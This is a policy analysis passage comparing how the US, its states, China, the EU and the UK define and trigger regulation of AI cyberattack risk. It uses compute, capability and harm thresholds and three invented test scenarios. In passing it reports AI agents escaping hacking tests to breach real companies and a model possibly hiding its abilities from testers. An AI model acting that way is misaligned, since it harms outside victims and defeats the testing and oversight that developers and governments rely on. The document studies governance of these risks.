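The report has not given governments a common vocabulary either. It uses "systemic risks" for the effects of AI spreading through society, such as job losses, but notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." The Hugging Face breach probably doesn't meet that definition, since OpenAI could shut its agents down, but it would very likely count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act.

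### The Seoul commitments and company thresholds

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Governments could advise, but each company would choose its own thresholds, and the commitments did not require any of them to cover cyberattacks.

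OpenAI and Anthropic treated cyberattack risk differently in their 2025 policies. OpenAI's framework counted a model as highly capable in cybersecurity if it could automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. Anthropic's policy had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for hacking, although the company tested for it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore both follow their own policies while only one had to add safeguards.

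Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. California's SB 53 has since made these frameworks mandatory for large developers, but it still lets developers choose their own thresholds.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

Common tests would make it easier to compare these thresholds. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government AI institutes to develop such tests. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. A year later the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

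The network's third joint exercise, in 2025, was its first on AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the cybersecurity tests. Every founding member took part except the United States. The institutes ran several models on public benchmarks, mainly to learn how to test agents rather than to assess how dangerous the models were.

CAISI allows one million weighted tokens on its capture-the-flag challenges, while AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its own cyber tasks. A score of 40% would therefore not mean the same thing in both countries, even if the institutes used identical tasks. The institutes would need to agree on details such as token limits before a treaty or law could refer to "passing" a shared test.

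Only two of the network's members, AISI and CAISI, produced the most useful joint result on hacking so far, the July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### The talks between the United States and China

Nearly all the developers of the most capable models are in the United States and China, but for two years the two governments held no official talks on AI. The last round had been in May 2024, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

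US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

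*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government accounts, which are almost identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November, and would "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese government of "AI incidents." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but that the Chinese text did not use it.

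Neither account defined an incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, in remarks reproduced in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

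Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The clearest written commitments are still in the September texts, where the two governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel.

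Such a channel would probably be most useful for cyberattacks. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers into critical infrastructure, much as they would in a military attack. A quick warning from Washington could explain what had happened, though Beijing might not believe it.

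Washington can send that warning only if it knows about the escape, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. The SI Force's order that American AI companies report such incidents specifies no penalty for failing to do so. China's rules rely on reports from the operator of the attacked network, which may not know that an AI model was involved, or whose it was. The two governments also need a lower threshold for "serious" than California's, because under the standard that state officials applied to the Hugging Face breach, Washington would not have warned Beijing if the victim had been Chinese.

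## Where definitions and thresholds agree and differ

The US state laws and the House bills on frontier AI agree closely about cyberattack risk because they use much of the same text. They share a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a harm threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a clause on unsupervised cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the United Kingdom's testing program have none of these.

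| Text | Words for the cyber danger | Defined? | What selects models or developers | Size of harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315, Massachusetts S. 2630 | A "cyberattack" with no meaningful human oversight | No | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The developer, using its own thresholds |
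| House FRONTIER Act (July text) | A "cyber weapon", or an unsupervised "cyberattack" | No | 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Same as California | The developer; licensed assessors for the largest; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency |
| Senate S. 2938 | No cyber term; "weaponization" and threats to critical infrastructure | Not applicable | 10^26 operations | None | Department of Energy |
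| Executive Order 14409 | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Not publicly | A classified score | None | Director of the NSA |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Misuse for cyberattacks, cyber weapons, attacks that agents start | By example | Grades based on use, intelligence and scale | None | Regulators in each sector |
| United Kingdom | No statutory term | Not applicable | None | None | Developers decide on access; AISI tests |

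The European Union's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a threshold that covered about 18 models instead of three by CSIS's count in May 2026. The EU also makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable regardless of its cost.

### The shared American text

Davis Wright Tremaine calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the Illinois General Assembly's text both list theft "by false pretense" alongside cyberattack, and both have the same exclusion for publicly available information. The FRONTIER Act has both provisions too. Because of a misprint, the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the act gives the compute threshold as 10 × 26 operations, or 260, instead of 10²⁶.

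According to CSIS, California cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. Michigan's bill still uses 100.

Even with a shared compute threshold, the heavier duties do not always fall on the same companies. Suppose two developers have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. One earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI. It is a large developer in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act, which requires at least $1 billion in spending over three years. The other earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion, so it is large under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois. The earlier House draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the basic duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws have no such exemption.

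Developers' own capability thresholds vary too. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks cover similar risks but sort them into different tiers. For example, xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, while another company uses three broad risk levels and rules out deployment only at the highest.

### No common definition of "cyberattack"

California, Illinois, Massachusetts and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all left "cyberattack" undefined. Most people would agree that the word covers shutting down a hospital's network, but it is less clear whether it covers scanning a company's servers for flaws or persuading an employee to hand over a password.

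The omission matters less for attacks that take or demand money, because the same clause covers theft and extortion by an unsupervised model. If a model emptied thousands of bank accounts, the clause would apply even if a court decided that the method was not a cyberattack. But if a model sabotaged a water company by wiping its control software and demanded nothing, the clause would probably apply only if that counted as a cyberattack.

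Usable definitions that would give developers more guidance than the word "cyberattack" already existed. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers included one based on unauthorized attempts to compromise computer systems or data. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization," and cites the relevant criminal laws. By itself, that phrase describes attacks that succeed, whereas the Commerce definition also includes failed attempts.

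China's framework relies on examples, such as cracking passwords and sending phishing emails. These examples settle the common cases, including some that the American texts leave open, but they give no test for new methods.

Members of Congress have not agreed on a term either. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta submitted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) adds "offensive cyber weapon" to the wording in the two bills in the table. The amendment also covers disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a "significant impact" on security, the economy or public health, but it sets no numerical threshold for that impact.

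Lawmakers may have left "cyberattack" undefined on purpose, since hacking methods change and definitions are hard to agree on. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Courts could eventually define "cyberattack" in the frontier AI laws, but probably only after an attack serious enough to cause a lawsuit.

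### Thresholds that measure different things

The thresholds in the table measure different things and can't be converted into one another. Training computation is an input, which a developer can add up from its own records. The NSA's test measures hacking ability, and the American harm figures measure the result of an attack. China's grades depend largely on where people use a system and how many do.

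Even governments that measure AI models' hacking ability use the scores differently. The UK's AISI publishes most of its scores, but they have no legal effect. The US NSA's scores are secret and may affect when a developer can release a model.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets the numerical thresholds in China's generative AI standard as a sign that regulators there are willing to impose standards based on capability. But those thresholds mostly concern content, not hacking.

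When the terms are vague, the result of an assessment depends heavily on who applies them. A developer assessing its own model has a commercial reason to interpret "cyberattack" narrowly. A security agency is more likely to worry about missing a dangerous model, which gives it a reason to set a low threshold.

### Does the CSIS finding hold for cyberattack?

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that they converge on using safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation to govern models. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm is catastrophic.

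Agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be if they were independent of one another. Four of the state bills share SB 53's definition, the same senator wrote both California bills, and Anthropic published its proposal to inform debates about such laws.

The comparison did not include China's framework, Britain's arrangements, or the federal order and bills of 2026. Adding them weakens its finding about how to govern. The FRONTIER Act fits the finding well because it includes all four measures. Executive Order 14409 includes only the assessment, which the government carries out in secret. It does not require developers to write a safety framework, publish one or add safeguards. S. 2938 also relies mainly on government testing. Britain's institute tests models if their developers agree. China's framework recommends testing and safeguards but does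 not center on a document that each company writes and publishes. All of these involve assessing the model, but they differ on who does it. The nature of cyberattack risk probably explains some of this, since the reasons for keeping a hacking test secret are also reasons for a government to run it.

Many countries also lack the institutions to carry out these measures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a World Internet Conference report with Chinese and Western contributors, assessed 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI risks in general. Most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

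CSIS puts cyberattack in the "nucleus" of risks that all the US bills accept, and that finding holds. CSIS finds the largest difference in the EU's additional concern with harms to society, but governments also disagree about which cyberattacks count. Michigan's bill and China's framework cover attacks that a person directs with a model's help. SB 53 excludes these attacks, and the FRONTIER Act covers some of them. Executive Order 14409 is based only on how well the model can hack, regardless of who would direct the attack.

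### Why the texts agree where they do

The shared wording was probably copied, because several legislatures are unlikely to have come up with "theft by false pretense" independently. WSGR Data Advisor describes the Illinois act as largely modeled on California's and New York's. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed it, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. CSIS suggests there was a "lock-in effect" in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward California's after California passed a less controversial version of its bill.

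Some copying probably happened between countries too. The first version of China's framework contains a cyber example similar to the one in Executive Order 14110, but it does not adopt the order's compute threshold.

CSIS attributes similarities between frameworks more to people and companies that worked on several at once, a process it calls coevolution. It doubts that the EU exported its approach to the United States, since EU negotiators used Biden's order as a benchmark. But shared experts do not necessarily produce common thresholds. The World Internet Conference report, which included contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the University of Cambridge and the British Standards Institution, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and deliberately sets no fixed number for parameters or computation.

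Company lobbying explains some of what is missing from the laws. CSIS attributes the removal of mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to industry opposition. New York also dropped a duty not to deploy high-risk models. At the federal level, some industry officials pushed to cut the government's proposed 90 days of access to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed up to 30 days.

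Companies also influenced the laws by example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 wrote this practice into law in 2025.

But lobbying cannot explain everything, because companies sometimes lose and often disagree. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois kept its audit requirement even though TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have no national standards to apply. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the emerging state approach into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. Under its plan, federal testers would examine models before release but could not block them. Khan points out that Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block a model's release.

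Events have had less effect on the wording. After Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump ordered a classified test, but Illinois kept California's clause. After the Hugging Face breach, China's drafters added wording on attacks that agents start by themselves. New York lawmakers added a rule for models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, probably because of the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but later removed it.

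### What would count as real convergence

Governments would converge in a meaningful way if they classified the same model or event the same way. Using the same terms does not guarantee this. Some rules can still differ, as in Illinois and California, which set different reporting deadlines but require reports of the same incidents.

To share a definition of "cyberattack", governments would need to agree on whether failed attempts count and whether the model must be acting alone. They would also need a shared way to assess hacking ability. Khan writes that there is no agreed method for evaluating cyber capability, and that existing measures, including the state laws and the EU's code, "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats."

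They would then have to connect test scores to harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores doing this with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different events so that a test result can change the estimate of the overall risk. In a much simpler calculation, suppose that criminals attempt 40 attacks a year on hospitals, that a model raises their chance of success from 5% to 15%, and that each successful attack costs $30 million:

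40 × (0.15 − 0.05) × $30 million = $120 million in extra expected losses a year

If two governments had agreed to restrict any model that added more than $100 million in expected annual damage, this model would exceed the threshold. But a government that expected only 20 attempts a year would estimate the damage at $60 million and would not restrict the model.

Governments could also accept compliance with one another's rules. Illinois SB 315 already allows this for federal rules. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its provisions on incident reporting and audits are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with the Illinois act to that extent. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify because it requires neither audits nor incident reports.

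Countries could make similar agreements about tests. This would be easier for Britain and the United States than for most countries, because AISI and CAISI have already tested models together. An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to reach, because each would have to trust the other's results and the main American test is classified.

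## Three test events under each regime

Capability triggers and harm triggers can bring the same model under a law at very different times, or leave it out altogether. Three invented events show the difference:

- Event A: A developer's unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It has harmed nobody.
- Event B: An AI agent under test breaks into one outside company. The company loses $2 million, and nobody is hurt.
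- Event C: A criminal directs a model through a ransomware attack on a group of hospitals. The attack seriously injures 60 people, mostly by delaying their treatment, and causes $1.5 billion in property damage.

The comparison assumes that the developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, that it is large enough that every tier of duties applies to it, and that each instrument is fully in force. In fact, President Trump has revoked Executive Order 14110, Congress has not passed the three bills, and most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027.

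| Instrument | A: capable model | B: escaped test agent | C: directed attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report to Commerce on training, security and tests | Report the test results, at most | No further duty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | No duty | Priority for prosecuting the criminal |
| S. 2938 | Mandatory federal testing | On the bill's list, but no duty to report | Probably on the list, but no duty to report |
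| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Too early for release approval | Too late for release approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessment; possible emergency order | Report within 72 hours | Probably a report within 72 hours; possible emergency order |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risk assessment, if the model could attack unsupervised | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| China's binding rules | No specific duty before a public launch | The victim may have to report | Hospitals report; an AI service reports the customer if it finds out |
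| UK practice | Testing if the developer agrees | No duty on the developer | No duty on the developer |

### Event A: a dangerous ability and no victim

The cyber example in Executive Order 14110 described this model almost exactly, and the developer would have had to report on its training plans, protection of the weights and red-team results. An equally capable model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have been below the order's compute threshold.

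The smaller model could still qualify under Executive Order 14409, which has no compute threshold, if its hacking score was high enough. Participation is voluntary, but the developer could then offer the government early access and send the flaws the model found to the order's clearinghouse.

Testing would be mandatory for the developer under S. 2938. The Energy Department could study the model for "risk of weaponization" before any adversary had tried to use it. According to the US Senate text, the department would then give the developer a formal report and recommend containment protocols and mitigation strategies, which the developer would not have to adopt. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval to release the model, but that requirement alone would not stop its own staff from using the model.

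The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, but the harm only has to be foreseeable. In Illinois, the cyberattack clause covers a model that could cause harm on a catastrophic scale by attacking without meaningful human oversight. The developer of such a model must address the risk in its safety framework and, under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The clause does not apply if the developer concludes that the model is dangerous only in the hands of a skilled human attacker.

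The FRONTIER Act would also cover a model that could give people non-public help with a cyber weapon. Very large developers would have an outside assessor. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, if a new capability means that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, the assessor would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict even internal use of the model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

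Neither text treats the discovery of a dangerous ability as a reportable incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June draft by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closer. It lists capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software, including by chaining vulnerabilities (combining several flaws into one attack). The model in event A fits that description, which doesn't require a victim or a forecast of a billion-dollar loss.

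China recognizes the danger in its governance framework, but its binding rules on generative AI would not apply until the developer offered the model to the public. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could test the model if the developer gave it access. Neither country's current rules would require the developer to submit the model for a test of hacking ability.

### Event B: a small breach by an agent under test

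The real breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the invented event but reached further. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

The FRONTIER Act applies most clearly, because the developer would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours, however small the harm. Missing the deadline could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that reported five days late could owe more than twice what the victim lost. The government could also require a very large developer to undergo an extra outside assessment.

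In Illinois, the developer would have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. The financial loss would have to be more than 500 times larger to reach the act's threshold for catastrophic harm. The developer might still have to report if the agent had deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but a break-in at one company does not prove that.

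The victim could file a report itself, because Illinois must set up a reporting system open to the public. Officials may review the report but do not have to. The victim could not sue for a violation of the act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the act's main duties. The victim would have to rely on other law to recover its $2 million.

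Under S. 2938, the breach would give the Energy Department a reason to study the model, but the developer would not have to report the breach. Under Executive Order 14110, the government might have learned of the breach from the red-team results. Executive Order 14409 does not require companies to report such incidents, though the White House's SI Force has separately told them to do so.

Executive Order 14409 orders the prosecution of people who hack with AI, but a developer whose agent escaped by accident would be hard to convict, because the main federal computer crime law generally requires that a person acted intentionally or knowingly.

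Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23. That ability might reduce the $2 million loss if the developer noticed the agent's escape in time.

Chinese rules would apply mainly to the company whose network the agent entered. Its loss of about 14 million yuan is well below the threshold for the highest category of incident, but it would still have to report if, for example, over a million people's data leaked. The United Kingdom has no reporting duty specific to AI developers.

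### Event C: a criminal directs the attack

Event C exceeds both harm thresholds in the Illinois act, but the developer probably would not have to report it. The act's cyberattack clause covers only unsupervised attacks, and here the criminal chose the hospitals, reviewed the model's work and decided when to encrypt their files. The model was also not evading control, because it was doing what its user wanted.

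Small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If the criminal had given the model only a list of hospitals and left it to plan and carry out the attack, the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks might apply. If the criminal had stolen the model's weights and used them for the attack, the developer would have to report the theft under a separate item, because the theft led to bodily injury. The state's need for information is much the same in all three cases. The developer may be unable to tell which case it faces until investigators have reconstructed what the criminal did.

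The FRONTIER Act would probably apply through its clause on non-public help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, which applies whether or not a human directed the model. If the model found an unknown flaw in the hospitals' software and wrote ransomware to exploit it, most of the conditions seem easy to meet. If it assembled the ransomware from published code, the developer could argue that the help was publicly available. The developer could also dispute that ransomware is a "weapon" or that an attack on several hospitals is a "single incident." The attack seems likely to count as a single incident if the criminal reached all the hospitals through one supplier, but less so if the attacks took place weeks apart.

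If the clause applies, the developer must report the attack to Commerce within 72 hours. If patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The Secretary of Commerce could then issue an emergency order if the model still presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill allows the order to restrict particular users, uses or means of access instead of shutting the model down for everyone.

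The FRONTIER Act would do less for the victims. If a licensed assessor had reviewed the model before the attack, injured patients could sue the assessor only if they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals could not sue the assessor for damage to their property.

The other American instruments would do less after the attack. The attack probably counts as a threat to critical infrastructure under S. 2938, but the developer could keep the model on the market as long as it cooperated with testing. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have made its main decision before the release. Executive Order 14409 would help mainly against the criminal, because it directs prosecutors to prioritize laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud.

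China's rules would apply to more of the people and organizations involved. The damage is more than 100 times the threshold for the highest incident category, so the hospitals would have to report within hours and could face fines for poor security. A public AI service that discovered the criminal's account would have to act against it and notify the authorities. A developer that had only published the model's weights would have few duties. In the United Kingdom, the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would likewise require operators of essential health services, not the model's developer, to report the incident.

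### Arguments about capability triggers

The best argument for a capability trigger is that it can apply during event A, when the developer can still limit access, improve safeguards and warn the makers of vulnerable software. After event C, the same steps might prevent another attack but could not help the 60 people already injured. Early action matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

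Early action depends on a test that people trust. A low score may mean a model is harmless. It may also mean the testers used poor software, gave the model too little time or failed to notice it hiding its ability. A developer that runs its own test has a reason to accept a low score. Government testing reduces that conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot check the result if the test is secret.

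Testing can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and agents in one of AISI's tests took unauthorized action against real organizations. A law that requires more capability tests therefore increases the need for secure test environments and a way to report escapes.

Even a good test goes out of date. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, a score that only one closed model can reach in January might be within reach of an open-weight model by August. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models small, but the exempted models would be just as capable of hacking as before. A regulator that can change the threshold itself, as the National Security Agency can under Executive Order 14409, doesn't have to wait for new legislation, but developers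 are then less certain what the law will require when they finish training.

Critics also object that capability triggers apply to defensive tools. The model in event A could help a criminal, but a software company could also use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. Testing the model's skill doesn't show how people will later use it.

The objection is strongest against a ban and weaker against a duty to notify the government or give defenders early access. But if a review under one of those duties delays a useful model by 30 days, attackers have another 30 days to exploit flaws that defenders might have found with the model. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how many attackers already have a similar model.

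### Arguments about harm triggers

Courts are used to deciding whether an event injured people and how much property it damaged, and they can do so without choosing a hacking benchmark or how many tokens to give a model. A harm trigger also does not cover a security tool that poses no foreseeable danger of serious harm, however capable the tool is.

Counting the harm in Event C is still not simple, because lawyers would dispute which patients the delays injured and which would have become worse anyway. If a court attributed only 45 of the 60 injuries to the attack, the event would not meet the casualty threshold, and the case would depend on the property damage. Real ransomware attacks also cause large losses of income from canceled treatment, which may not count as property damage.

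A trigger based on foreseeable harm can apply before anyone is hurt, but it relies on a forecast instead of a capability test. The Illinois act gives precise figures for the harm but none for its probability, requiring only a "foreseeable and material risk." Two teams might put the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion unsupervised attack at one in 50 and one in 5,000, making the expected loss $30 million or $300,000 a year. With so few comparable attacks to study, both estimates might be defensible, and the company could prefer the lower one.

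A trigger based on actual harm doesn't require anyone to forecast the harm, but it applies too late for the first victims. Its supporters can reply that the prospect of punishment changes behavior beforehand, but that works only if the punishment is large enough and follows from the harm. In Illinois, the largest penalty for breaking the act's main rules is $3 million per violation, or 0.2% of the property damage in event C. It applies to failures such as a missing report or audit, not to the attack itself. Ordinary lawsuits could cost a developer far more, though the victims would have to prove the developer was responsible.

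### Research on risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because the likelihood and size of harm are what people ultimately want to control, but think developers can assess capabilities more reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

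A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose again that criminals attempt 40 attacks on hospitals a year, that 5% succeed without the model, and that each success costs $30 million. With a limit of $100 million a year in extra expected losses, the highest acceptable success rate with the model is:

0.05 + $100 million ÷ (40 × $30 million) ≈ 0.133, or about 13%

Testers would then look for a benchmark score that corresponds to a 13% success rate against real hospitals. This is the weakest step, because the tests use simulated networks. The acceptable success rate also depends on the number of attempts, and rises to about 22% at 20 attempts a year. Bayesian networks can make such assumptions easier to inspect, but they still need evidence about real attacks.

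Compute thresholds don't require these estimates. In Event A, the threshold would select the assumed model without anyone having to test it first, which supports Heim and Koessler's defense of compute as a first filter. But it would miss the equally capable smaller model, which supports Sara Hooker's doubts about compute as a proxy for risk. A compute filter is therefore safest when regulators have another way to reach models below the threshold.

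### Why many regimes combine triggers

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. During and after training, the developer can test what the model can do. Damage can be measured only after something goes wrong. A law can therefore use compute to decide who must run tests, capability to decide which precautions they need, and incidents to find out what the tests missed.

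The FRONTIER Act largely follows this order, although it lets developers set the capability thresholds. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, also combines two stages. According to an Axios description quoted by Tech Policy Press, it would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

A law's coverage depends on how it combines its triggers as well as on which ones it includes. Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each cover 80% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. A law that requires both triggers covers 64% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8), while a law that requires only one covers 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The second law also covers more harmless models. If each trigger wrongly covers 10% of harmless models, requiring both covers 1% of them and requiring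 only one covers 19%.

Illinois requires both a large amount of training computation and a foreseeable catastrophe, which keeps the number of regulated companies small but leaves out capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU comes closer to accepting either condition, because the European AI Office can also designate models below the compute threshold.
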